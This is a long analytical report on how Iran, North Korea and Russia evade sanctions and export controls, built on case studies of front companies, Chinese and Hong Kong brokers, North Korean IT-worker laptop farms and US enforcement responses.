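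The same round of sanctions covered Ma Jie, a Chinese agent for the firm that makes engines for Iran's Shahed attack drones. Seven Turkish companies, several with names that suggest food, textiles or tourism, sent hundreds of thousands of dollars to Ma's two companies in Hong Kong. One of those paid another Hong Kong firm more than $450,000 for aluminium castings and spark plug caps. A bank might have wondered why a Turkish company with a food or textile name was paying for engine parts, but the payment for the parts came later, from Ma's company.

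Ali Majd Sepehr's company in Iran impersonated small American businesses to buy goods from other small American businesses, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Economic Fury Targets Iranian Network Defrauding U.S. Firms to Supply Tehran's Military*. Iran Watch's *Sanctioning Iranian-Affiliated Fraud Network Targeting American Companies* (2026) reports that conspirators set up websites that mimicked real firms. An associate in Italy paid for the web domains from a US account. Freight forwarders in the United States then shipped the goods to two front companies in Dubai.

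To the seller, such an order looked like a domestic sale, which hardly raises the usual questions about foreign end users. The buyer was also using the name of a real firm with its own trading history. The seller could have exposed the trick by calling that firm at a number found somewhere other than the website. The Treasury says Sepehr defrauded dozens of companies of millions of dollars, which suggests that some were never paid.

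Jamshid Ghomi lived in California and ran a computer networking company in Tehran. The U.S. Justice Department alleges in *CEO of Iran Tech Company Arrested on Federal Charge* that he smuggled more than 250 metric tons of networking equipment into Iran between 2014 and 2018. Prosecutors say he made hundreds of purchases through his own eBay and PayPal accounts and sent the goods to intermediaries in the Emirates. They say he told the intermediaries to keep his name off the shipping papers, and twice had equipment hidden inside larger shipments. His alleged customers included the Iranian defence ministry and the agency that runs the nuclear programme.

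Ghomi brought his profits back less directly. He withdrew money from the company's account at an Iranian bank, and within days matching sums reached his American accounts from unrelated companies in Hong Kong, Turkey, the Emirates and the British Virgin Islands. The pattern suggests that an exchange house kept the money in Iran and had its companies abroad pay him the same amount. Prosecutors put the total at more than $15 million. Ghomi called it a foreign inheritance and, while building a mansion in Newport Coast, never reported an annual income above $20,684.

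Reza Dindar managed a company in Xi'an, China, that bought American goods for Iranian firms while claiming the goods would stay in China, according to Iran Watch's *Iranian National Pleads Guilty in Scheme to Smuggle Military Related Technology* (2026). The Seattle broadcaster KIRO 7 (2026) reported that in 2011 and 2012 his group bought parts for three military sonar systems from a business in western Washington. A grand jury indicted him in August 2014. Panama arrested him at the U.S. government's request in July 2025, almost eleven years later, according to the Justice Department's *Iranian national pleads guilty in scheme to smuggle military related technology*.

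### After the UN sanctions came back

The UN lifted most of its sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. In August 2025, Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of the UN sanctions, which took effect on 27 September.

UN sanctions should matter most where American ones carry the least legal weight, because every member state has to apply them. Even a government that ignores US lists is supposed to freeze the assets of companies the UN has named. But China and Russia rejected the return of UN sanctions as invalid, which leaves a serious gap because so many of the front companies are in Hong Kong and mainland China.

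The US Treasury reported in November 2025 that a three-man partnership had moved hundreds of tonnes of missile propellant ingredients from China since 2023 for Parchin Chemical Industries, a state importer under a UN asset freeze. One partner ran companies in the Emirates, India and Germany.

The United States has sanctioned one network after another since September 2025. Kurdistan24's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Network Facilitating Iran-Venezuela Drone Trade and Missile Proliferation* covers a round of sanctions that included a Venezuelan aircraft company. The U.S. Treasury Department described a later round, against buyers of chemicals and machinery in Iran, Turkey and the Emirates, as its fourth since the UN measures returned. By April 2026 the United States was at war with Iran and destroying its missile stocks. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Economic Fury Targets Iranian Missile and UAV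 Procurement Networks* names 14 more targets and reports that Iran was trying to rebuild production and relying increasingly on Shahed drones.

In August 2026 the U.S. Treasury Department announced a broader campaign in *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day*. It sanctioned nearly 60 people, companies and ships, and widened its power to punish foreigners who work in Iran's technology, shipping, aviation, gold and digital-asset sectors. It also said it would give each country a deadline to shut down Iranian activity on its territory.

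One of the targets was Sweet Ocean, a Hong Kong company that obtained laser optics and other sensitive goods for an Iranian military university. A sister company in Shenzhen offered purchasing services specifically for Iran. Several companies that sent money to Sweet Ocean also made payments for sanctioned Iranian exchange houses. This overlap could help investigators, since a payment company found through oil money may lead them to a buyer of laboratory equipment.

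### Why the networks last

Iran's defence ministry or one of its subsidiaries was a customer in the Liu, Rah Roshd, Ghomi, Sepehr and Sweet Ocean cases. US agencies have not reported any connection between the five networks. If they were separate, the ministry had several suppliers at once, and losing one would not have cut it off. American police also cannot arrest the officials in Tehran who place the orders, so those officials can keep ordering.

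There is less evidence that Iran replaces its brokers quickly. In several cases it did not need to, because the same people kept working for a decade or more. Liu was in China, beyond the reach of an American warrant, and Amidi kept buying after he was put on the sanctions list himself. Ghomi allegedly continued for more than ten years while living in the country whose laws he was breaking. Insiders at suppliers can also help. Iran Watch's *Massachusetts Man Convicted of Violating U.S. Sanctions Against Iran* (2026) describes an employee of an American microelectronics maker who helped an Iranian firm obtain parts for navigation systems.

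The networks replace companies more easily than people. The Institute for Financial Integrity's *Navigating the Convergence of Sanctions Evasion, Export Control Evasion, and Money Laundering* (2025), citing a Treasury release, lists the creation of new companies after sanctions as a warning sign of Iranian procurement. Ships can also change names. In June 2025 OFAC identified the *Shun Kai Xing* as it tried to carry machinery for Iran's defence industry. By November the ship was called *Honestar* and was trying to sail under false flags.

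These cases are a biased sample because they include only networks that US agencies found and chose to publicise. A front company that failed after one refused order would rarely appear in a press release, so the typical Iranian network may not last as long as Liu's. Undetected networks are missing too, and some may have lasted longer.

### What Russia could copy

Iran has faced sanctions of some kind since 1979, so it had much more practice at evading them than Russia did when Russia came under sweeping sanctions in 2022. *Developing Bad Habits* (Keatinge, 2023), a paper for the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, asks what Russia might learn from Iran. Keatinge considers Iran's methods the most sophisticated and wide-reaching of any sanctioned state.

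He describes how Iranian banks, exchange houses and special trading companies handle foreign trade for sanctioned industries through front companies that their agents abroad set up. The fronts can sell Iranian goods under false papers and pay for imports, so Iran can both earn and spend foreign currency. A senior Iranian official called such intermediaries "hidden subsidiaries" in a live debate in 2021.

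Iran has also tried cruder methods. The Revolutionary Guards moved banknotes in bulk to the Emirates to exchange them for dollars, and smuggled currency and gold to Turkey on commercial flights. Keatinge doubts that cash could support even a mid-sized economy whose trade is worth tens of billions of dollars. The same objection applies more strongly to Russia, whose economy is several times larger.

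Like Iran, Russia needs to sell oil and gas and to import parts for its weapons, but it had options that Iran lacked. China and India had not joined the sanctions and were buying its oil openly, and until February 2022 most of the world's banks and manufacturers had treated Russia as an ordinary customer. Russia had to reroute this existing trade in a hurry, without the decades Iran had to build up its agents abroad.

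Keatinge found some direct cooperation between Russia and Iran, such as reported plans to connect their bank-card networks and financial messaging systems. But he mostly predicted that Russia would learn from Iran, and wrote in June 2023 that evidence of a complete Russian adaptation had not yet emerged. His account of Iran also relies heavily on OFAC's public statements, so it describes methods that the US had already discovered.

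## How does North Korea buy goods with almost no legal trade?

Iran can hide an order for parts among Dubai's legal trade, and until 2022 Russia bought many of its parts openly. North Korea has far less legal trade in which to hide its orders. The UN Security Council at first aimed its sanctions at the country's weapons programmes and illicit income, according to the National Committee on North Korea (NCNK) in Washington. After the nuclear and long-range missile tests of 2016 and 2017, the Council made the sanctions nearly comprehensive. A European or Japanese manufacturer that received an order from Pyongyang today would almost certainly refuse it.

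North Korea therefore has to buy in other people's names. *In China's Shadow* (2016), a report by C4ADS, a Washington group that maps illicit networks from public data, concluded that the weapons programmes depend on networks abroad to find and finance key components. Investigators have also recovered foreign parts from fallen North Korean rockets, which supports this conclusion.

### Trading staff, diplomats and Chinese brokers

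The fullest account of how North Korea buys goods comes from defectors who worked for its state trading companies, the firms that buy abroad for the government. John Park of Harvard and Jim Walsh of MIT interviewed them over three years and presented the results in November 2016 at an event transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Stopping North Korea, Inc* (2016).

Walsh said the managers of these companies used to stay near the border and make day trips into China, while rusty freighters brought many of the goods along the coast. From about 2009 the managers moved into Chinese cities with their families. Their children went to local schools, and they looked to their neighbours like ordinary expatriate business people. Many also held diplomatic credentials, which let them stay for years, long enough to learn which Chinese firms were capable and willing.

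Those firms could place orders as normal customers, which the North Koreans could not do themselves. A private Chinese broker bought the goods for his own company and hired other Chinese companies for the transport and sometimes the finance. The North Korean customer often paid in full only on delivery, so the early stages of the deal produced no payment that a bank might notice. Sihai Cheng, by contrast, made his Iranian customers pay in full before shipment.

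Much of the money for these purchases was already in China. North Korean coal mines came into production just as prices peaked, and Park argues that the regime kept a good part of the earnings there and used them to pay for goods. That money did not have to cross a border to reach a Chinese broker.

Most of the trade between the two countries was harmless, and the forbidden goods travelled through the same companies and ports. Park and Walsh considered an item more or less in North Korea once the broker had closed the deal and set his shippers to work. They wanted the authorities to step in earlier, while the trading company and the broker were still negotiating.

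### Dandong Hongxiang's offshore companies

The best-documented of these brokers is Ma Xiaohong, who owned most of Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Development, a trading company in the Chinese border city of Dandong. US officials said the company handled more than a fifth of all trade between China and North Korea in one year, according to a 2016 press report archived by News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news articles.

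The American case against Ma is about payments. OFAC had sanctioned Korea Kwangson Banking Corporation, a North Korean bank, which cut it off from the New York banks that handle most dollar payments. Prosecutors allege that Ma and her colleagues used front companies to make dollar payments on the bank's behalf. An American bank that handled one of these payments saw a company in Hong Kong or the Caribbean paying a supplier, with no North Korean name in the message.

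The Justice Department (2016) dates the conspiracy from December 2009 to September 2015 in the criminal complaint, which a judge signed in August 2016. A grand jury indicted the company, Ma and three executives in July 2019. By then prosecutors had counted over 20 front companies in Hong Kong, Britain and three island tax havens (Anguilla, the Seychelles and the British Virgin Islands), according to *Chinese nationals charged with North Korea sanctions evasion* (2019), by the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher. These remain allegations, and China does not extradite its own citizens.

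Chinese authorities detained Ma in 2016, soon after C4ADS published its findings and Park and Walsh briefed officials in Beijing. Park left open whether the timing was a coincidence. Chinese media presented her as a corrupt party official, and Western media as a sanctions breaker. The offshore companies had disguised who was paying, but they could do little to hide a firm that handled a fifth of North Korea's main trade.

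### Glocom's radios

The UN Panel of Experts, which investigated breaches of the North Korea sanctions for the Security Council, found that North Korean intelligence agents ran Glocom, a company that looked Malaysian. Glocom's website advertised more than 30 radio systems for "military and paramilitary" customers. Reuters reporters who saw the Panel's report went to look for the company's office in Kuala Lumpur and found an unmarked door on the second floor of a rundown building (Arab News, *N.Korea spy agency runs arms operation out of Malaysia, UN says*, 2017).

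The Panel named two Malaysian front companies, International Golden Services and International Global Systems, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). An office in Pyongyang was behind both, using the name of Pan Systems, a real company in Singapore. The office bought components and sold finished radios through bank accounts, front companies and agents, mostly in China and Malaysia. Parts suppliers would have thought they were selling to an Asian electronics buyer, and foreign armies would have thought they were buying radios from a Malaysian manufacturer.

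The real Pan Systems denied any involvement. Its managing director told Reuters that it had ended relations with the Pyongyang office in 2010, but Defense News (2025) reports that the company claimed to have left North Korea in 2007. Neither date fits well with the travels of Glocom's director, Ryang Su Nyo, an agent of North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau. She went to Singapore repeatedly between 2010 and 2016 to meet the head of Pan Systems, and stopped in Malaysia to see other Glocom representatives.

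Exposure hurt Glocom but did not close it. Malaysia promised an investigation, but five months later *Glocom Is at It Again*, on the blog Arms Control Wonk, reported that the company still seemed to be in business. It also reported that the Malaysian registry showed consequences for most but not all of Glocom's firms. The Panel also gathered evidence of attempted sales to Eritrea and Syria. North Korea's own army appears to use the equipment too, according to NK News' *North Korean soldiers spotted with sanctioned firm's tech for first time*.

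### Did sanctions produce better brokers?

Park and Walsh claimed that sanctions left North Korea with better brokers than before. Each new round made it riskier for a Chinese firm to serve a North Korean customer, but most private brokers stayed and asked for a higher commission. The higher commissions then attracted more capable firms. Walsh said the North Koreans had "monetized that risk".

Park and Walsh did not conclude that sanctions were useless. Larger Chinese financial firms, which wanted to do business in New York or Zurich, had begun to hire compliance officers and avoid North Korean money. To disrupt the buyers without simply raising the price, Park and Walsh suggested that governments pay informers, since everyone in the business was working for money, and that host countries shorten the stays of trading-company staff. Vietnam had just expelled two North Korean diplomats over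 illegal deals, and a replacement would need time to learn the market.

Jonathan Pollack, a Korea specialist at Brookings, pointed out at the same event that the interviews were few, dated from about 2014 and relied on the defectors' honesty, and that one of the trade charts stopped in 2011. He also asked whether there was a limit to the fees North Korea could pay. That question matters most for the argument, because a buyer on a fixed budget who pays each broker more must eventually buy less, and sanctions would then be working even while the brokers improved.

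Ma's company fits the argument in one respect, because the alleged conspiracy began after OFAC had sanctioned the North Korean bank, which then needed someone who could move dollars discreetly. But able brokers may have come for the legal business and taken on the illegal business later. In October 2009, two months before the starting date in the complaint, the Chinese premier Wen Jiabao visited Pyongyang and signed agreements on economic cooperation. Park himself thinks Chinese companies took the agreements as a sign that trade with North Korea was acceptable, and that trade then rose steeply. Separating the two explanations would require knowing what brokers charged before and after each round of sanctions, and those figures are missing.

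C4ADS drew a more hopeful conclusion from similar facts. It found that a small number of interconnected Chinese firms handled the vast majority of trade with North Korea, and argued that governments could defeat the network by targeting them, as Fortune's *North Korea's Complex Sanctions-Evading Network Could Be Defeated* (2017) reports. The two views are compatible, because if high fees attract large, capable firms, more of the buying passes through companies that are easy to see and have a lot to lose, as Ma did. Eight years later, though, *North Korea's Black Knights and Dark Networks* (Mallory, Geneson and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, still advised Washington to consider pressing China to be stricter with sanctions evaders on its territory. Either governments never went after those few firms consistently, or others took their place.

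### The workers behind the screen

Since the Park and Walsh study, North Korea has built up a business that needs no ships or brokers. It sends programmers abroad, many of them to China and Russia, to take remote jobs at Western companies under false or stolen identities, and their wages help fund its weapons programmes. Thousands of these workers bring in up to $600 million a year, according to UN estimates cited by Fortune (2025). That figure is probably close to a ceiling, because an IT worker in Russia or China may earn up to $10,000 a month, and even at that rate 5,000 people would have to work constantly to earn $600 million. The state keeps 85–90% of the revenue, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026).

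A programmer in Dandong can write code for a company in Ohio, but the company will mail his laptop to an American address. It may also want to see his face, check his papers and pay his wages into a bank account. He needs someone in the United States to help with much of this.

Christina Chapman of Arizona hosted laptops for North Korean workers who got jobs at 309 US companies and earned about $17.1 million, or roughly $55,000 per company. She received the laptops, installed software that let the workers control them from abroad, and filled in identity forms. The scheme used the stolen identities of nearly 70 Americans. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Woman Gets Eight Years for Part in $17m North Korean Scheme* reports that she ran more than 90 laptops and sent another 49 laptops and other devices abroad. Photographs from a 2023 raid on her home show each machine labeled with the employer's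 name and the stolen identity. She pleaded guilty in February 2025 and was sentenced to more than eight years in prison.

On 13 October 2026, the US Justice Department (2026) announced a larger set of cases, with charges against 14 people, two arrests, searches of known or suspected laptop farms (homes where helpers keep the remote workers' laptops running) and the seizure of about 187 devices. Prosecutors allege that the group held jobs at more than 70 companies from 2019 to 2025 and collected about $3 million, according to *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026). *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that one American who appears in the indictment but has not been charged allegedly ran a shell company that served the scheme.

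The table sets out what the helpers provide, from these two cases and the FBI's notice.

| What the employer wants | What the helper provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An address for the laptop | A home where it stays switched on and connected | More than 90 laptops at Chapman's farm; about two dozen in the Ohio case (alleged) |
| Proof of identity | A name, a driving licence or an old social media account | A Pennsylvania man's name and a fraudulent licence (alleged) |
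| A face on camera | Attendance at interviews and meetings | Paid stand-ins, according to the FBI |
| A drug test or fingerprints | A urine sample or a set of prints | Paid helpers, according to the FBI |
| An account for the wages | Accounts that receive the pay and send it on | More than $320,000 through accounts in false names (alleged) |

Some of these jobs, such as receiving a parcel or giving a fingerprint, require someone to be physically present. Others require someone with a legal identity, whose name is on tax and bank records and who can therefore draw a salary. Stolen identities meet some of these needs, and prosecutors in the Ohio case allege that the helpers filed false employment records with federal agencies for more than 25 victims. But someone still had to keep the laptops at home, and American police could reach that person but not the programmers.

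Workers paid in cryptocurrency also need helpers to turn it into ordinary money. In October 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned two Russians, accusing each of exchanging or laundering about $3.5 million for a North Korean company (Greig 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*). The Treasury also sanctioned the North Korean who leads a delegation of IT workers in Russia and checks that they meet their earnings targets.

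The workers have responded to the raids much as Park and Walsh would have expected, by paying outsiders to do more. The FBI reports that they now keep more laptop farms with fewer machines in each, so that they lose fewer machines in a raid. The Texas raids fit this pattern, with 187 devices taken from more than 40 homes, or under five per home, compared with 90 at Chapman's. Some workers also pass whole jobs to freelancers in Pakistan, India or Nigeria for a fraction of the salary.

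Park and Walsh's brokers were experienced traders attracted by high fees. The IT workers instead look for Americans in financial trouble, whom they expect to ask few questions, and tell them stories about displaced Eastern Europeans or East Asians who need a temporary American presence. These helpers are cheap to hire and easy to replace, but probably more likely to make mistakes. When helpers try to stop, the workers sometimes threaten them with violence.

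The security company CrowdStrike, which assisted law enforcement, expects the raids to have a limited, mostly local effect, though its head of counter-adversary operations argues that each seized laptop raises the cost of the scheme. Employers also have no simple way to filter out these workers. The FBI warns that no single sign identifies them, because their habits closely resemble ordinary remote work, and that aggressive screening would shut out honest applicants.

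### After the UN Panel

The Panel of Experts that exposed Glocom stopped work at the end of April 2024. Russia, by then a buyer of North Korean weapons, had vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate in March, though the sanctions stayed in force.

The Glocom case illustrates the loss. The Panel's experts obtained an invoice, traced the bank accounts and front companies, and got answers from the head of a Singapore company. They could approach any government on behalf of the Security Council, and the Panel included Chinese and Russian members, so its findings were harder to dismiss as an American view. Its regular reports also published the evidence, including forged shipping papers, which prosecutors, banks and journalists could use.

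Eleven governments set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), in October 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The team's first report, published on 29 May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia (Yu 2025, Newspim). Its second, in October 2025, covered North Korean hacking and IT workers.

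The third is MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (September 2026). The Security Council had ordered all countries to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. The team estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 were still working in at least 17 countries, and that they earned the government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. Russia disguises some of the North Korean workers as students, and some build military drones there. The range for the number of workers is wide mainly because the team's estimate for China alone runs from 20,000 to 70,000.

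MSMT draws on its members' intelligence as well as public sources, so it may know more than the Panel did on some subjects. Before publishing, it notified 35 governments and offered to publish any new information they sent. But it has no UN mandate, and neither China nor Russia is a member. None of MSMT's three reports has focused mainly on purchases of parts through Chinese brokers, which the Panel regularly covered.

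The coal trade that once paid those brokers has recovered. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reports that the Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights, a campaign group in Seoul, and the British research group Data Desk found that banned coal and mineral exports had rebounded through a shipping network in China and Russia. The end of UN monitoring may have helped, but Russia's closer ties with Pyongyang could also explain part of the increase. In late October 2026 the eleven governments and the European Union promised to keep monitoring. North Korea's foreign ministry replied that sanctions would not work, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

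## How did Russia replace its suppliers after 2022?

Unlike North Korea, Russia had a large legal trade before February 2022. It bought more than half of the foreign electronics, bearings and machine tools that matter most to its weapons makers from countries that then banned the sales. Direct shipments from Germany, the Netherlands, Czechia and Poland, which had sold the most, collapsed at once.

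Russia also needed far more parts than Iran's centrifuge programme or a North Korean missile workshop. Sihai Cheng sold Iran about 1,200 pressure transducers at nearly $1,800 each. One Russian order from 2022 included 2,000 ordinary microcontrollers for $5,300, or about $2.65 each. A single Geran-4, a jet-powered Russian attack drone, holds at least 98 foreign components, so a thousand drones need at least 98,000. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a study from the KSE Institute in Kyiv, argues that this need for scale makes the trade more mundane than the spy stories suggest. Russia needs many suppliers and distributors willing to risk sanctions, and above all countries that do not apply the controls.

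Russia had made some preparations. Its monthly imports of integrated circuits and similar parts from the Netherlands rose from about $20 million in 2021 to $63 million that December, which looks like stockpiling. Its military and intelligence services had also used front companies for years to buy the few things they could not get openly. After the invasion, Russia needed front companies for ordinary purchases too.

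### Fifty customs codes

The usual export-control lists describe goods by technical performance, and many of the parts in Russian missiles are too ordinary to appear on them. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2023) note in *A Strategic Challenge* that an unlisted item needs a licence only if its end user or end use is forbidden, and that resales often hide both.

From March 2022, BIS began to require licences for all goods under certain customs codes if they were going to Russia. Customs offices around the world classify goods with the same six-digit codes. Code 8542.31, for example, covers processors and controllers, whether they end up in a washing machine or a cruise missile. A seller can tell from the code and the destination that a licence is needed, without finding out who will use the chip. Customs officers in other countries can look for the same code.

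The Common High Priority List gives the codes for the goods that matter most to Russia's weapons makers. BIS compiled it with the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom. According to the EU's explanation, reproduced in Respectus' *List of Common High Priority Items*, the list is based on parts recovered from the battlefield. By May 2023, BIS was giving exporters special guidance on nine codes. It published a list of 38 that July and added seven in September, and BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) has 50.

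| Tier | Number of codes | Goods | Reason for the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Integrated circuits, such as processors and memory | Critical to precision-guided weapons; Russia makes none and few others do |
| 2 | 5 | Radio and network equipment, some capacitors | Russia may make some but prefers Western ones |
| 3.A | 16 | Diodes, transistors, connectors, cameras | Used in weapons, with more suppliers to choose from |
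| 3.B | 9 | Bearings, optical parts, navigation instruments | Mechanical and other parts used in weapons |
| 4.A | 11 | Equipment for making and testing electronics | Needed to produce components |
| 4.B | 5 | Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts | Needed to produce metal parts |

The list is a warning to exporters, banks and shippers about where the risk is highest. The licence requirement comes from a much longer set of codes in the US regulations, and BIS added 522 codes to that set in June 2024.

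Customs codes don't distinguish an American chip from a Chinese one. They also depend on the shipper's honesty. In one case described below, a buyer had a package for Germany declared as two duffle bags.

### Where the trade went

For some goods, Russia switched to Chinese brands, which Chinese firms could sell openly because China had not joined the controls. For others, especially advanced circuits, it kept buying Western brands through companies in third countries.

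Russia clearly switched suppliers for static converters, which change electricity from one form to another. It had bought them in roughly equal amounts from China and from the countries that later imposed controls, but by 2025 China supplied 95% of the reported exports. Hong Kong replaced the Western suppliers in the trade codes for processors and other integrated circuits. In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, the second edition of the KSE study, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) suggest this could mean that most of these circuits are still Western products arriving by a new route.

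Wreckage from Russian drones shows the same split. By May 2026, Chinese parts made up 65% of the foreign electronics in the older Geran-2, while more than 70% of those in the two newer jet-powered models were American, according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026).

The table gives the main routes for goods on the Common High Priority List. Almost all the figures are from the two KSE studies.

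| Route | Reported size | Goods |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 25–30% of Russia's imports before the war, 75–85% since | Every tier, including nearly all machine tools |
| Hong Kong | Largest source of Tier 1 | Integrated circuits |
| United Arab Emirates | About 5% of imports in 2023 | Electronics, in the SH Brothers case |
| India | $137 million in August 2024, $7 million in September | Tier 3.A electronics |
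| Malaysia | $20 million in August 2024, under $1 million in most months of 2025 | Tier 3.B, such as bearings |
| Kazakhstan | No data after February 2024 | Tier 3.B and network equipment |
| Turkey | No reliable figure | Restricted goods from France and Latvia, in one case |

These are shares of what Russia's trading partners report, and Russia no longer publishes detailed customs data. The Emirates report no trade by product. Hong Kong, Turkey and the Emirates also import so many of these goods for their own use and lawful resale that nobody can tell which part continues to Russia. The figures for China are firmer. Chinese customs recorded $1.9 billion of listed goods going to Russia in the first half of 2025, according to *Despite falling oil and car shipments dragging down headline trade figures*, an analysis by the Stockholm research centre SCEEUS. *Russia is shifting its foreign trade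 massively towards China*, from the Vienna economic institute wiiw, cites estimates that 80–90% of the chips and components for Russia's arms industry have come through China and Hong Kong.

Hong Kong has not been an easy substitute, though. Risinger and colleagues found that its monthly sales of Tier 1 goods barely make up for what Dutch suppliers alone used to send. Russia's total imports of listed goods have stayed below half their old value for long periods, and it pays its Chinese suppliers a growing mark-up.

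New intermediaries appeared within weeks of the invasion. The Justice Department's *Russian National Arrested and Extradited to New York* (2026) alleges that from about March 2022 Alexander Suvorov ran front companies in Hong Kong, including GS Group Limited, that ordered components from American firms and forwarded them to Russia. Sweden extradited Suvorov in October 2026. In May 2022, the Russian businessman Mikhail Nikolaev set up Evol Group in Turkey, and by early 2023 it was receiving restricted goods from a French and a Latvian company. Kharon, a sanctions research firm, found that Evol appeared to send the goods on to a Russian importer that Nikolaev also owned.

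Companies in Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan can send goods on to Russia with few checks because these countries belong to a customs union with it. By mid-2023, BIS had named all three among 17 common transshipment points, along with neighbours outside the union such as Georgia and Uzbekistan. In one case, Manfred Gruber, sales director of an Italian ammunition wholesaler, had American ammunition worth over $540,000 sent to Kyrgyzstan, although the US licences required it to stay in Italy. Most of it went on to Russia, and in August 2026 a court in Brooklyn sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Arms Dealer Sentenced to Prison for Conspiring to Export American Made Ammunition* (2026).

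But the two KSE studies found little evidence that Western exporters moved their Russian trade into the customs union on a large scale. The main exception is network equipment, which Sweden, the United States and Latvia began to send there in larger amounts. The union may look more important than it is, at least by value, because it is convenient for smugglers.

Routes can also close quickly. In early 2024 Russia began buying large quantities of electronics from India, which by August was its second-largest supplier after China. A December 2023 order by President Biden had allowed the United States to penalize foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. A senior Treasury official reportedly reminded Indian banks of this in July 2024, and by September the trade had fallen by about 95% from its August peak. The warning probably worked because the banks could lose more in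 US business than they could earn from Russian orders. A small trading company with no other business has much less to lose from US penalties.

### Eight addresses in Hong Kong

Many such companies share an address because corporate-services firms in Hong Kong provide registered addresses and temporary offices, and one firm can serve many companies from a single room. When a shell company attracts attention, its owner can replace it with a new one at the same address.

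It is hard to restrict the provider by listing its name, because it does not buy anything, its name usually does not appear on the export papers, and the seller may never have heard of it. Its address does appear on the papers, because the customer gives it as its own. On 12 June 2024, BIS therefore put eight Hong Kong addresses on the Entity List without naming any company at them. According to the law firm Akin Gump, BIS had verified that a significant number of risky companies were connected to these addresses.

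A sale now needs a licence if the purchaser or recipient uses one of those addresses, under whatever name. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Additional Export Restrictions to Counter Russian Aggression*, the measure also makes it riskier for providers to lend an address to a client they have not checked. A provider with honest clients has a reason to turn shell companies away, because one bad client can cut off all the others from American goods.

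Export Compliance Daily's *Adding Only Addresses to Entity List Could Cause Screening Challenges, Industry Says* (2024) reports that industry officials warned BIS that listing addresses without company names could make screening harder. Software that compares customers' names with a list will miss an entry that has no name, and people can write the same address in several ways. A shell company can also move to an unlisted address, just as it could take a new name. Hillary Hess, who directed regulatory policy at BIS, said shell companies had been a problem when she arrived 36 years earlier and would probably remain one.

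The approach also needs officials to keep adding entries. By late November 2026, BIS had gone more than a year without adding any company to the Entity List for supplying Russia, YAC News reports. BIS had said in June that it used the list and its other tools every day.

### Serniya's helpers in America

Serniya Engineering, a Moscow wholesaler, led a procurement network directed by Russia's intelligence services, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2022). Its customers included the defence ministry, the state nuclear company Rosatom and the security service, the FSB. Prosecutors say its illegal purchases from the United States date back to at least 2017. The Russian investigative outlet The Insider counted government contracts worth 5.2 billion roubles, about $56 million, at the core of the network.

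Prosecutors say the network divided the work among its members. Aleksey Ippolitov, who was connected with two state research institutes, collected orders from Russian laboratories and arms makers. Yevgeniy Grinin and Svetlana Skvortsova, at Serniya's partner company Sertal, decided how to fill them. Boris Livshits, who had once lived in Brooklyn and spoke English, bought the goods from American firms, often under the name "David Wetzky". Alexey Brayman received packages at his home in New Hampshire, relabelled them and sent them on, mostly to Hamburg. Vadim Yermolenko, in New Jersey, opened bank accounts for the shell companies, and Vadim Konoshchenok carried some of the goods from Estonia into Russia.

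Livshits created 16 shell companies in the United States, with names like Strand Networks and Trailgate Systems. Their orders looked like domestic sales, as Ali Majd Sepehr's purchases for Iran had, and in this case the payments also came from American banks. The money had come from abroad one transfer earlier. On 31 July 2019, for example, a front company in Britain paid $18,550 into the account of one shell, Strandway LLC, and Livshits sent $18,500 of it to a technology firm in Colorado the same day.

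The group also kept the amounts it declared and paid below the thresholds that trigger reports. A US exporter must file an electronic record if a shipment needs a licence or is worth more than $2,500. Livshits bought an oscilloscope for about $25,000 in April 2022, and Brayman sent it to Hamburg with a declared value of $2,482. Livshits had paid $9,900 towards another oscilloscope in 2020, when businesses had to report receipts of more than $10,000 to the tax authorities. A customs officer who knew the price of that model could have spotted that the $2,482 value was false, but few officers would have.

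BIS put Serniya and Sertal on the Entity List on 3 March 2022, and OFAC sanctioned them four weeks later. Brayman allegedly made at least four more shipments of test equipment in April and May. The sellers he and Livshits bought from had no reason to connect Strandway with either Moscow company.

Only the helpers outside Russia were arrested. Yermolenko pleaded guilty, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to 30 months, according to the Justice Department's *New Jersey Resident Sentenced to 30 Months in Prison*. More than $12 million had passed through accounts he owned or controlled. A Greek member of the network, Nikolaos Bogonikolos, got 15 months, and Brayman also pleaded guilty. The case against Konoshchenok ended after the United States removed him from the country. Ippolitov, Grinin, Livshits and Skvortsova are in Russia.

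### Two companies in Brooklyn

SH Brothers dealt in larger quantities of cheaper parts. Salimdzhon Nasriddinov founded it in Brooklyn in June 2021, eight months before the invasion. His partner, Nikolay Goltsev, lived in Montreal and had spent years buying components for Russian firms as an account manager at a Canadian distributor. Russian buyers sent Goltsev their lists, and he ordered from American manufacturers and distributors as "Nick Stevens" or "Gio Ross". Nasriddinov received the goods in Brooklyn, had them repackaged and sent them abroad. Goltsev's wife, Kristina Puzyreva, handled money through many bank accounts.

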